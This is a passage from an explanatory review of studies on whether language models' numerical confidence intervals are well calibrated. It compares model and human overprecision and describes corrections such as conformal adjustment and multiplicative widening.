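An interval is most useful if a wide one indicates a poor estimate. Renda and colleagues tested whether a model's stated uncertainty was larger for statistics where its error was larger. This held for health statistics, but not reliably for jobs or company finance. Results varied more between subjects than between models, so a good result on one subject is weak evidence of how the same model will do on another.

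### Forecasts and newer models

A model may have seen the answer to any question about the past. *QuantSightBench* avoids this with 1,000 questions about numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. One question is how large the year's silver supply deficit will be, in millions of ounces. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles before giving a 90% interval.

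Gemini 3.1 Pro had coverage of 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 73.6%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage of the eleven models, at 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. All eleven models gave wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, when their estimates were worse, but did not widen them enough. For answers between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%, but for answers above 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%.

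A model can have low coverage even when its intervals are wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were wide but contained the true value only 68.0% of the time, which gave it a poor interval score on the benchmark's logarithmic scale. GPT-5.1 had almost the same coverage as GPT-5.4 but a clearly better score, so it was better at putting its intervals in the right place.

In forecasting tournaments, people and models answer the same questions, but the best-known series for models offer little evidence about the coverage of intervals. These series, which include ForecastBench, FutureX and Metaculus's AI benchmarking series, consist mainly of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, as *QuantSightBench* notes.

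In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in any of these studies, and small Gemini models. They asked each model for priors on regression coefficients, given as a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient. A coefficient is the amount by which an outcome, such as the price of a house, changes with one feature, such as its number of rooms, when the other features stay the same. The resulting 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the case. Each dataset had only six to ten coefficients, so 10% means one coefficient out of ten, and neither extreme is a good estimate of a model's general coverage.

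The researchers attribute the misses to how the models tended to describe the effect of each feature alone, without holding the others fixed. For example, houses with more rooms cost more, but largely because they are bigger. Among houses of the same size, an extra room may add little to the price. A model's interval can be accurate for the first relationship and still miss the coefficient the researchers are scoring, which measures the second.

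Zou and Liu found that the average of twenty draws from a Gemini model was no closer to the truth than a single draw. They also found that errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws, reworded prompts and the two companies' models. The spread between several answers can therefore be much smaller than the error they share.

The models can adjust their stated uncertainty when they obviously lack information. When Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with labels like "feature_1", Opus 4.7 gave every coefficient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on every draw, which is a common default for a vague prior. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also gave means close to zero, but its standard deviations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. On three physics and economics problems where Gemini did have the names, its standard deviations averaged about 0.15. Adjusting is harder when a question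 sounds familiar but the model doesn't know the answer.

### More reasoning, more information

In the *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* experiments, coverage didn't change significantly with more reasoning effort, although intervals became wider relative to the estimates. Several models answered more questions, and probably harder ones, at higher effort, which could hide real gains in coverage. Opus 4.5 largely avoids this problem because it answered nearly every question at every setting, and its median error hardly changed. Renda and colleagues also found that reasoning effort made no consequential difference for o4-mini.

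In forecasting, by contrast, more reasoning improved some models' coverage. With some background information in the prompt, Opus 4.5's coverage in *QuantSightBench* rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort, and its interval score also improved. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two to three percentage points, little more than chance could produce with 1,000 questions. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Reasoning may help when the prompt contains information to reason about, but do little when a model is trying to recall a figure, such as how many Germans are conscientious. Nobody has tested this on a common set of questions.

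Evidence on whether web search helps is also mixed. The Zagreb researchers gave models web search on 25 questions from each source and report results for four models. Overall, estimates got worse with search, and were closer to the truth than those made without it in only 39.8% of comparisons. Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 77%. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, improved from a median error of 5.5 to 2.6, but on only 32 questions, so this could be chance. The researchers suggest that search results interfere with a good model's existing knowledge. Alternatively, the models may have adopted published figures for slightly different groups or definitions. These results cover only the accuracy of the estimates, so they don't show whether search changed how often the intervals contained the true value.

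In the forecasting benchmark, access to news articles generally raised coverage, most of all for open models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. The articles came from the months before the outcome and often dealt directly with the subject. But coverage was lower on questions where models searched more, falling from about 86% with one search to 65% with five. This is probably because models search more on hard questions and don't widen their intervals enough to match.

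### Could the models be reporting sampling error?

The wording of the question may explain some of the low coverage. The Zagreb researchers wanted intervals that allow for everything the model doesn't know, but in their question about conscientious Germans they asked for "a 95% confidence interval". In survey reports, this phrase usually refers to *sampling error*, the uncertainty that remains because the pollster questioned only some people. If 20% of 500 people give a certain answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the interval runs from 16.5% to 23.5%. A model with only a vague idea of the percentage might guess 20% and give the interval that a pollster would report.

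None of these studies tests this explanation, so what follows is only a rough check using their numbers. The interval from 16.5 to 23.5% extends 17.5% of the estimate on each side. Suppose a model attached this relative margin to every answer, and its errors followed a bell curve with the median error that the researchers measured. Its coverage can then be compared with the real one:

| Model | Median error | Calculated coverage | Measured coverage |
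|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 23% | 39% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37–71%, depending on effort | 21% | 20.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 91% | 10% | 9.5% |

The agreement is closer than we should expect from such a crude calculation. Real errors don't follow a bell curve, and some of the questions are about salaries or body mass, not percentages. The margin also depends on the percentage and the sample size. For 500 people, it would be 9% of the estimate if the estimate were 50%, and 38% if it were 5%. A model that put 15 or 20% either side of every estimate, whatever the question, would also produce the same coverage. The calculation does show that intervals about as wide as a pollster's would be narrow enough to give coverage this low. It also shows that the large gap between Opus and Haiku could come entirely from the accuracy of their estimates, with no difference in how well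 they judge their uncertainty.

Some prompts are more likely to cause this misreading than others. Another of the Zagreb questions asked what percentage of Americans "answered 'yes'" to having smoked at least 100 cigarettes, which sounds even more like a request for a survey result. Renda and colleagues told their models to express uncertainty about the population figure, not the variation between individuals. That rules out a different mistake, but sampling error is also uncertainty about the population figure, so a model could still have based its answer on that. Their quantile version is the hardest to misread, because it explains the 5th percentile as a value with "only a 5 percent chance the true value is below this". If the misreading were important in their study, this version should have produced noticeably wider distributions and better calibration than the direct one, but it made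 no consequential difference.

The misreading can't explain why models are also overconfident on questions that don't involve sampling. *QuantSightBench*'s forecasting questions ask for a "prediction interval" for a single future number, such as the silver deficit, so there is no sample of people whose size could determine the width. Epstein and colleagues' question about pennies doesn't involve a sample either, yet GPT-4o-mini's coverage on such questions didn't rise with the nominal level.

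The wording may still partly explain why the Zagreb figures are so much worse than the rest. Opus 4.5's 95% intervals contained the true value only 42.6% of the time there, while its 90% intervals on the forecasting questions contained it between 65 and 73% of the time, even though 90% intervals should miss more often. The background information that came with the forecasting questions, or the obscurity of the Zagreb statistics, could also have contributed to the gap. Somebody could easily test this by asking the same models the same 400 questions, but replacing "confidence interval" with a request for one value that the true figure has only a 2.5% chance of falling below and another that it has only a 2.5% chance of exceeding, and checking whether the intervals become wider.

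## Do intervals widen when more confidence is demanded?

A model's 95% intervals may miss the truth too often because the model underestimates its errors, or because the "95%" in the prompt has little effect on what it writes. Asking for the same quantity at two levels helps to tell these apart. A forecaster's 95% interval has to be wider than their 60% interval, because being right more often means allowing for more values. The main exception is a forecaster who is certain, who can give the same single number at every level. For the bell curve centred on 400 km with a standard deviation of 61 km, the 60% interval runs from about 349 to 451 km and the 95% interval from about 280 to 520 km, which is 2.3 times as wide. A forecaster who thought their errors were half their actual size would give intervals half as wide at both levels, but the ratio would still be 2.3. The comparison therefore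 works even if nobody knows the true answer.

### Five levels on the same questions

Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, varied the confidence level they demanded from two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They collected questions with numerical answers from existing test sets: 3,262 on company finances, 2,058 from medical exams, and 1,606 from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions. Each prompt specified a confidence level of 60, 70, 80, 90 or 95%, and the researchers ran every combination five times.

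These are the shares of GPT-4o-mini's intervals that contained the true answer:

| Questions | 60% level | 70% level | 80% level | 90% level | 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 17.04% | 16.05% | 18.25% | 18.95% | 21.14% |
| Medicine | 60.39% | 59.81% | 60.61% | 60.41% | 60.31% |
| MMLU | 68.85% | 68.01% | 68.09% | 68.21% | 67.05% |
| MMLU, with step-by-step reasoning | 81.21% | 80.66% | 80.93% | 80.07% | 79.56% |

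Coverage on MMLU was slightly lower at the 95% level than at the 60% level. Only the finance questions show a clear rise, of about four points, where the prompt demanded 35. GPT-3.5-turbo did no better, and its coverage on finance fell from 7.4% to 6.2%. (The finance questions come from a dataset built around company reports, and the published prompt has no slot for a report, which may be why both models did so badly on them.)

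Bahaj and colleagues describe the models as overprecise throughout, but the MMLU results don't support this at every confidence level. With step-by-step reasoning, coverage was 21 points too high at the 60% level and 15 points too low at the 95% level. A model that gives much the same interval at every level will be overconfident at high levels and can be underconfident at low ones. A study that tested only 95% intervals would miss the underconfidence.

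The researchers also calculated the correlation between the confidence level and the width of the interval. It was between −0.009 and 0.012 for both models on all three sets of questions, which they take as evidence that width doesn't respond to the level. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because their description suggests that they pooled the raw widths from all questions, and the answers differ enormously in size. The MMLU answers average about 12 billion, and half of that average comes from a single answer of 9.8 trillion. If a model's widths were proportional to the answers, and it widened every interval exactly as a bell curve requires, the pooled correlation would still be at most about 0.014 on MMLU and 0.008 on the medical questions, because widths would vary far more between questions than between levels. GPT-4o-mini's correlations on the medical questions were 0.010 and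 0.012, but a model that followed the instruction perfectly could also have produced correlations this small.

The flat hit rates are better evidence, but they aren't conclusive. If GPT-4o-mini had more than doubled the widths of its intervals, some misses should have become hits, but perhaps not many if its answers were either exactly right or very wrong, as is common with calculations. The ratio of the two widths for each question would have shown how much the intervals widened.

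The prompt may also contain an error. It defines the lower bound by the chance that the right answer falls below it. At the 95% level that chance should be (100 − 95)/2, or 2.5%, but the formula in the paper's appendix is 100 − 95/2, which gives 52.5%. The prompt's next sentence correctly asks the model to be 95% sure that the answer lies between the bounds. If the mistake was in the prompts and not only in the paper, the models received contradictory instructions, which could explain some of the flatness.

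### Width and difficulty

Bahaj and colleagues checked whether interval width varies with anything other than the requested confidence. They divided each interval's width by the larger of its two bounds in absolute value, then averaged the results. An interval from 300 to 500 km scores 200/500 = 0.4, and it would score the same in metres. The average was highest for finance, lower for medicine and lowest for MMLU. The hit rates suggest the same order of difficulty. The researchers conclude that the models are aware to some degree of what they don't know, but can't adjust their confidence when instructed to.

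The first half of that conclusion is plausible, and *QuantSightBench* found the same relation between width and error among questions in a single benchmark. But the comparison of three datasets is rough, because the score depends on the kind of answer as well as on uncertainty. An interval from −5 to 5 scores 2, while no interval with two positive bounds can score more than 1, and changes in a company's finances are often close to zero or negative. The prompt also told the models to give wider intervals the less sure they were. If they did, they were following an instruction about width, which makes it harder to claim that they can't follow such instructions.

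### Orders of magnitude

Epstein and colleagues found a similar plateau at higher confidence levels. Their benchmark, FermiEval, consists of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, such as how much force a tennis player exerts on a ball served at 120 mph. They tested the models on 500 of these questions, asking for intervals at the 90, 95, 99 and 99.8% levels. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so there is no clear trend. Across models, the 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time on average.

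The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, all small and inexpensive. The Grok model is listed as Grok 3 mini in one place in the paper and Grok 4 Fast in another. Three open models with up to 32 billion parameters were also overconfident. These results, like those of Bahaj and colleagues, are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

Two features of the benchmark could make coverage flatter across confidence levels. One is that the prompt required each bound to be a whole power of ten, so a model could only move a bound by a factor of ten or more. Suppose a forecaster understood the levels perfectly and its uncertainty had a standard deviation of half a power of ten. It would want bounds 0.8 powers of ten either side of its estimate at the 90% level, 1.0 at 95% and 1.3 at 99%. All three round to 1, so it would give the same interval each time.

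The answer key also contains at least one probable error. It gives 10^13 as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 mm across, so the number should be about 3 × 10^14. The benchmark would therefore count the correct answer "10^14 to 10^15" as a miss at every confidence level. Errors like this can't explain most of the shortfall, because intervals that the researchers built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities reached 85 to 90% coverage with the same key.

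The interval scores are another check on whether the models widened their intervals. Each score is the average width plus a multiple of the average miss, which is 20 at the 90% level and 200 at 99%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 30.96 at 90% and 321.91 at 99%. If intervals that contained the answer count as a miss of zero, its average miss was at most 1.55 powers of ten at 90% and at least 1.56 at 99%, unless its average interval at 99% spanned more than ten powers of ten. Its misses should have shrunk if it had widened its intervals substantially. Grok's misses didn't shrink either. GPT-4o-mini's seem to have fallen slightly, from about 1.3 to 1.2 powers of ten, so it may have widened its intervals a little.

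### The perception tunnel

To explain the plateau, Epstein and colleagues propose a *perception tunnel*. They assume that a model has inferred a full probability distribution for the answer but has access to only a slice of it on any one run. The slice is continuous and randomly positioned, and it contains a fixed share β of the probability. The model reports the correct quantiles of the slice as if the slice were the whole distribution.

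With β = 0.65, the model would perceive only a 65% slice of the bell curve for the distance from Paris to Lyon. On one run, the slice might go from the 10th to the 75th percentile, or about 322 to 441 km. For a 90% interval, the model would cut off 5% of the slice at each end and report 332 to 435 km. On another run, the slice might go from the 30th to the 95th percentile, and the model would report 374 to 485 km. Each interval contains 90% of its slice, but only 0.65 × 0.9 = 58.5% of the full distribution.

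In general, if a confidence level allows a share α of misses, the interval contains a share β(1 − α) of the full distribution. This is also the coverage if the full distribution is well calibrated. With β = 0.65, the predicted coverage is 58.5% at the 90% level, 61.8% at 95% and 64.4% at 99%. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%. The first figure is about two standard errors above the prediction, but the fit is tolerable. The test is weak, though, because β(1 − α) rises by only a tenth between the 90% and 99% levels, so almost any theory in which something other than the level limits coverage would fit about as well.

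Lower levels are a better test, because coverage should be 58% higher at the 95% level than at 60%, whatever β is. Bahaj and colleagues used one of the same models at both levels. Neither paper makes this comparison, so the following is only a check on their published numbers, with β chosen for each set of questions to match the coverage at 95%:

| Questions for GPT-4o-mini | Measured at 95% | Predicted at 60% | Measured at 60% |
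|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 21.1% | 13.4% | 17.0% |
| Medicine | 60.3% | 38.1% | 60.4% |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 42.3% | 68.9% |

The finance questions show about half the predicted difference, and the other two sets show none. No value of β would make the prediction fit the MMLU results, because a slice of the distribution can't contain more than the whole, so coverage at the 60% level should never exceed 60%.

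The theory could still hold if GPT-4o-mini knew many of the answers. When a distribution has all its weight on one number, any slice of it is that number, so the model's intervals would contain the correct answer at every confidence level, and only the remaining questions would show the effect. If it knew 60% of the MMLU answers, the predicted rise would shrink from 25 points to under three. This is possible, but the tunnel would then explain very little of the data.

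The theory also predicts that lower bounds will scatter widely across repeated runs, because the slice moves. In the example, they should range from about the 3rd to the 38th percentile. Epstein and colleagues prove that the 5th percentile of many such lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds converge on the honest 90% interval. Intervals do scatter somewhat in practice, since combining three of GPT-4o-mini's into one that spans them all raised coverage on MMLU from 68 to 76%. But in Zou and Liu's experiments with regression coefficients, repeated draws from newer models shared nearly all of their error, and averaging such draws can't recover a distribution that none of them reflects.

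Epstein and colleagues suggest that the reasoning a model writes before it answers might narrow the range of possibilities it considers. Once a model has written that a penny is 2 cm wide and that Pennsylvania covers a certain area, it calculates the answer without accounting for doubt about either figure. If so, reasoning should make intervals too narrow for the error that remains. On MMLU, reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage by about 12 points, perhaps because it made the estimates more accurate, so those results don't isolate this effect.

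### Newer models respond, but too little

*QuantSightBench*, by contrast, found that all three larger models it tested (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) widened their forecast intervals as the confidence level rose from 80 to 90 to 95%, with background information in the prompt. Coverage still fell below the nominal level each time, and by more at higher levels. The wider intervals improved the scores of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, but not those of Gemini 3 Pro.

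Stating a confidence level also makes some difference. When the researchers asked for an interval without specifying a level, GPT-5.4's coverage was 68.2%, compared with 75.3% when they asked for 90%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 67.0% and 73.6%. Even without a stated level, both models' intervals had most of the coverage they had when the researchers asked for 90%.

The growing shortfall is a clue to its cause. Suppose a model's intervals came from a bell curve with a standard deviation 30% too small, and each had the correct width for its level under that curve. Coverage would be about 63% at the 80% level, 75% at 90% and 83% at 95%, so the shortfall would shrink from 17 to 12 points. A perception tunnel with β = 0.8 would give coverage of 64, 72 and 76%, so the shortfall would grow from 16 to 19 points. The forecasts look more like the second pattern. The same pattern would also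 appear if a model widened its intervals too little at each step, or if its errors were occasionally far larger than a bell curve predicts.

Between 2024 and 2026, models may have learned to widen their intervals when asked for more confidence, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The forecasting questions came with background information and asked about the future, while Bahaj and colleagues mostly used exam questions, many of which have exact answers.

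### People's intervals are too narrow as well

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating how well you did, overestimating how well you did compared with others, and being too sure that your answer is right. *The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found the third kind, overprecision, to be the most persistent. The first two can reverse. On easy tasks, for instance, people tend to underestimate their own performance while believing they beat others.

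When people give 90% intervals, typically only 40 to 60% of them contain the truth. People also widen their intervals only slightly when asked for more confidence, and in one experiment their 75% and 99% intervals did not differ significantly in width. In another experiment, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many contained the truth. Their average estimate was about six, when it should have been nine if they had followed the instruction. This suggests that people don't fully believe their own 90% intervals, so they may be less overconfident than the intervals imply.

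Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, attributes overprecision to failing to consider the ways one could be wrong. Someone might estimate the distance from Paris to Lyon by remembering a two-hour train journey and guessing an average speed of 200 km/h. They might allow for an error in the speed but not consider that the journey may have taken longer than they remember. The perception tunnel expresses a similar idea mathematically, since it also involves ignoring some possible answers.

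Another explanation is that people want to give informative answers. A mechanic who says that a repair will take "two or three days" is more helpful than one who says "between an hour and a month", although the second is more likely to be right. Everyday questions rarely come with a percentage, so people may answer the experimenter as they would anyone else and pay little attention to the "90%". This would explain both the similar widths at different levels and the answer of six in ten. It also fits an experiment with 80% intervals, in which coverage was 39% when people gave an interval directly but 57% when they gave each bound separately. People giving one bound at a time would have less reason to make the interval narrow, because a higher lower bound is not more informative on its own.

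A preference for informative answers can't be the whole explanation, because people are also overprecise when nobody asks them for an interval. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* asked people for single estimates and penalized errors in one direction more than in the other. How far people should shift their estimates depends on how uncertain they are. If somebody has the bell curve centred on 400 km and loses nine times as much per kilometre for guessing too high as for guessing too low, the guess that minimises their expected loss is the 10th percentile, or about 322 km. If they say 380 km, they are behaving as if their standard deviation were 16 km instead of 61. In the experiments, people shifted their estimates less than their actual knowledge justified.

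### Which explanation fits the models?

Neglected possibilities can explain why a model's intervals are too narrow, but not why they are equally wide at 60% and 95% confidence. A forecaster who overlooks half of the ways to be wrong should still cover more of the other half when asked for more confidence. This explanation may fit the newer models, which widen their intervals, but it can't explain GPT-4o-mini's results on MMLU and medicine.

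Those results look more like the model is giving intervals of a habitual width. It could do this without trying to be helpful, since it learned from text in which people gave useful ranges, usually without stating a confidence level. When someone asked GPT-5.1 to forecast Montreal's population in 2027, it added an unrequested "plausible range" of about 4 to 5% either side of its estimate. If a model gives such ranges whatever percentage the prompt contains, its coverage will be the same at every confidence level. On questions that are easy for it, coverage will then exceed 60% when the prompt asks for 60%, as it did on MMLU. The habitual width can't be a fixed percentage of the estimate, though, because relative width changes with difficulty.

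The small models may not have understood what the confidence level means. Bahaj and colleagues consider this but prefer the explanation that the models can't regulate their confidence on instruction, because the interval widths vary with what the models know. That doesn't follow, because a model could register that a question is hard without having learned what should change between "60%" and "95%". Repeating with models the experiment in which people judged their own ten intervals would be more informative. If a model gave ten intervals at the 95% level and then estimated that about six were right, it would be treating the percentage differently when judging an interval than when producing one. If it estimated nine or ten, it would be either sincerely overconfident or repeating the number in the prompt.

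A less likely cause is that the model lacks internal information about spread. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), researchers trained a *probe*, a small program that reads a language model's internal activations, to predict the distribution of numerical answers the model would give if sampled many times. The probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the sampled answers, and its 95% intervals contained about 95.5%. The activations therefore hold enough information to construct intervals of different widths for different confidence levels, although these intervals describe the spread of the model's own answers rather than where the true value lies.

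## Can better questions or later correction repair the intervals?

If a model's activations contain enough information to produce intervals of different widths, a better prompt might help the model use more of it in its answer. Changing the format alone made little difference in Renda and colleagues' study, but other researchers have had the model reason first, answer several times or review its own answers.

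### Reasoning, averaging and second looks

Bahaj and colleagues tried all three. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o-mini, whose average coverage over the five confidence levels rose from 60.3 to 67.5% on medical questions and from 68.0 to 80.5% on MMLU. GPT-3.5-turbo's coverage barely changed, going from 48.3 to 48.8% on medical questions and from 59.4 to 58.3% on MMLU. Even with reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's coverage on medical questions rose only from 66.9% at the 60% confidence level to 68.5% at the 95% level.

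The researchers also averaged the lower bounds and the upper bounds of three GPT-4o-mini intervals for the same question. Coverage fell to 65.2% on MMLU and 56.5% on medicine, and rose by less than half a percentage point on finance. Averaging helps when guesses scatter around the truth, but many of these questions have exact answers that the model either knows or doesn't. Suppose the answer is 4 and three runs give "4 to 4", "4 to 4" and "10 to 10". Two of the three intervals contain the answer, but their average, "6 to 6", does not. Averaging nine intervals from different confidence levels lowered coverage further, to 61.8% on MMLU. Giving narrow intervals more weight lowered it to 46.7%, although the weight is undefined for a zero-width interval like "4 to 4", which may explain some of that drop.

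For self-refinement, the prompt presented three of the model's own intervals as answers from a group of people and asked the model to choose the most likely one, then propose a better one. On MMLU, the chosen intervals had 67.5% coverage, about the same as the originals, but the newly proposed ones had 58.9%. On medicine, coverage was 60.6% for the chosen intervals and 51.0% for the new ones. Bahaj and colleagues note that people tend to improve when they see other people's answers, but those answers contain new information, and the model saw only its own. Asking for a better interval may also have encouraged narrower ones, though coverage alone can't show whether the new intervals were narrower or just in worse places.

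### Several estimates in one reply

A prompt can also ask the model for several possible answers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this with single probabilities and quantities, not intervals. The models gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. Asked how likely it was that a keen hiker and birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club, one model answered 2%. Asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. Only one of 45 planned tests showed an effect clearly above the size Jhang had set in advance as important, and in that test the five-estimate format increased the errors.

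A follow-up tested four non-reasoning models on problems whose correct probability can be calculated from a base rate, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The average error was 5.1 percentage points when the models answered directly and 0.8 when they did a short piece of arithmetic first. It was 7.8 points when the prompt asked for several candidate answers and 10.5 when it also asked for weights. Averaging the same candidates equally changed the error by less than 0.1 points, so the request for weights must have changed which candidates the models wrote. On a second set of problems, about combining percentages from two groups, listing candidates reduced the error, but most of the gain from weighted candidates came from one model.

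These results give reason to doubt that more candidates improve judgement, but they don't show whether the spread of the candidates would make a good interval. Jhang examined whether wider spreads go with larger errors, but only in an exploratory analysis, and left the question to future tests.

### Widening by a factor

People who have learned that their ranges are too narrow can't just widen them, because they may have done so already and don't know when to stop. One remedy, designed for people rather than models, is to deliberately start with the naive range and widen it by a fixed factor. In a classic experiment, people's 50% ranges contained only about 33% of the true values. On a bell curve, the central third extends 0.43 standard deviations either side of the middle and the central half extends 0.67, so the naive range should be made about one and a half times as wide to cover 50%.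 Tripling the width of that 50% range gives a 95% interval.

For quantities that can't be negative, the correction stretches ratios instead of differences. If someone's naive range for the distance from Paris to Lyon is 320 to 500 km, the geometric midpoint is 400 km and each bound is a factor of 1.25 away. Raising 1.25 to the power of 1.5 gives 1.40, so the 50% range becomes 286 to 559 km. The 95% interval runs from about 147 to 1,090 km.

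The weakness of this procedure is that the factor is an average over many people. It would make a cautious person's ranges too wide and leave a rash person's too narrow. With a language model, a researcher can ask the same model hundreds of questions and measure how much its ranges need widening.

### Conformal adjustment, step by step

*Conformal adjustment* does this with a set of calibration questions, whose answers the researcher knows and which are not used in the final test. Suppose the researcher wants 90% coverage and has 19 calibration questions about distances. The model gives an interval for each, and the researcher measures how far the true answer is from the nearer bound. This miss is positive if the answer is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. For an interval from 300 to 500 km, the miss is 40 km if the true answer is 540 km and −90 km if it is 390 km.

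Next, the researcher sorts the 19 misses from smallest to largest and takes the 18th. Say eleven are negative and the other eight are 5, 10, 20, 30, 45, 60, 90 and 200 km. The 18th is 90 km, so the researcher moves both bounds of every new interval outwards by 90 km, and "300 to 500 km" becomes "210 to 590 km". If the 18th miss were negative, the intervals would shrink, so the method also corrects underconfidence.

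The 18th miss is the right one because the miss on a new question from the same pool is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The widened interval contains the truth if the new miss ranks in the first 18 places, which has a 90% chance. In general, with n calibration questions and a share α of intervals allowed to exclude the truth, the miss to use is in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 95% coverage, this is the 19th miss, which is 200 km. For 99%, it would be the 20th, which doesn't exist here, so that level requires at least 99 calibration questions.

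The 90% coverage is also an average over possible sets of calibration questions. With 19 questions, about one set in twelve would give intervals with less than 80% coverage. With 500, the coverage would usually be within three points of 90%.

### Adding and multiplying

Epstein and colleagues used this version on FermiEval. The bounds there are powers of ten, so an adjustment of 3 would turn "10^12 to 10^14" into "10^9 to 10^17". Coverage came close to the nominal level for all three main models, and their interval scores (lower is better) improved:

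| Level | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, before | 30.96 | 27.92 | 28.93 |
| 90%, after | 21.57 | 20.78 | 23.32 |
| 95%, before | 63.73 | 55.58 | 59.25 |
| 95%, after | 43.62 | 42.68 | 42.57 |
| 99%, before | 321.91 | 237.57 | 318.56 |
| 99%, after | 122.24 | 108.98 | 125.31 |

On average, the scores fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The researchers also built intervals from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. This method needs no correction from past misses, but its intervals did less well. They scored 191 at the 99% level and 33 at the 90% level, where the raw intervals scored better.

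The corrected scores are still very high. When coverage equals the nominal level, the interval score is the average width plus twice the average distance between the true answer and the intervals that miss it. For GPT-4o-mini at 99%, this sum is 109 powers of ten. If its corrected intervals averaged 30 powers of ten wide, the few that missed would be off by about 40 on average. Some FermiEval answers have enormous exponents, and a handful of these could dominate the score. Still, intervals as wide as those in this example would be of little use, even though their coverage is right.

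*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* widens intervals by multiplying instead of adding. For each calibration question, it divides the distance between the estimate and the truth by the width of the model's interval. It then takes the appropriate one of these ratios, q, and extends each new interval q times its original width on either side of the estimate. Suppose a model puts the share of very conscientious Germans at 20%, with an interval from 16.5 to 23.5%. The width is 7 points, so with a q of 3 the new interval extends 21 points either way, from −1 to 41%, and would be cut off at zero.

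This raised coverage from below 45% for every combination of model, reasoning effort and data source to near 95% for most of them. q was typically between 2 and 5. The paper describes this as expanding the intervals two to five times, but the new intervals extend q widths on each side, so they are four to ten times as wide as the originals.

Multiplying preserves any information in the model's widths. An interval that was twice as wide as another before the correction is still twice as wide afterwards, whereas extending both intervals by 90 km at each end would shrink that ratio. Multiplying also works when questions have different units, such as percentages and salaries. But if the widths are arbitrary, multiplying magnifies meaningless differences, and it can't widen an interval that has no width. FermiEval's prompt instructed models to give the same power of ten twice when they were nearly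 certain, so a multiplier would have left those answers unchanged. The Zagreb version also discards any asymmetry in the original interval, because it always centres the new one on the estimate.

The Zagreb corrections are based on few questions. The researchers used 100 from each source and set aside 30% of the answers for calibration. With 30 answers at the 95% level, the rule uses the largest ratio, so one odd question can determine the width of every new interval in its group. The paper recommends at least 15 questions per group, but the rule needs 19 to give a finite 95% interval. Using the largest of 15 ratios would guarantee only about 94% coverage.

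### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, a condition that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also gives for the general method. Roughly, this means that shuffling the two sets together would change nothing relevant. A correction learned from health statistics is therefore not guaranteed to work for salaries. It might make salary intervals far too wide, since Renda and colleagues found models overconfident about health and, if anything, underconfident about jobs. This is a practical problem because people mostly want intervals for questions that nobody has answered yet, and they may have no similar questions to calibrate on.

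Even with exchangeable questions, the guarantee is for average coverage, not for each question or type of question. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) studies a neural network, not a language model, that forecasts British electricity prices. The network's 90% intervals contained 89.5% of prices over 2025, but only 51.2% in the 123 hours when electricity cost more than £150 per megawatt-hour, and 11.5% in the 52 hours when it cost more than £200. Conformal adjustment, updated through the year, raised overall coverage to 90.0% and the average width from £32.5 to £34.1. Since it adjusts all the intervals in a period by the same amount, the extra £1.6 of width is unlikely to have helped much in the expensive hours. The interval score became slightly worse, from 51.2 to 51.7, because there was so little average overconfidence to correct.

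Good coverage after correction is also not evidence that the model can estimate its own uncertainty. A program that answers every question about distances with "0 to 0 km" misses by the full distance each time. If the 18th smallest of 19 such misses is 9,000 km, the corrected interval is always −9,000 to 9,000 km, which has 90% coverage on similar questions. All of the interval's width comes from the record of past errors. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues more generally that such procedures impose calibration from outside the model.

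The probe in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* predicts how much a model's answers vary between runs, whereas a conformal interval is based on the model's past errors. If a model gives 450 km for Paris to Lyon on every run, an ideal probe would predict an interval of almost no width, but a conformal interval would be wide if the model had often been wrong by 60 km. The conformal interval is better for somebody planning a journey.

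### Training on the score

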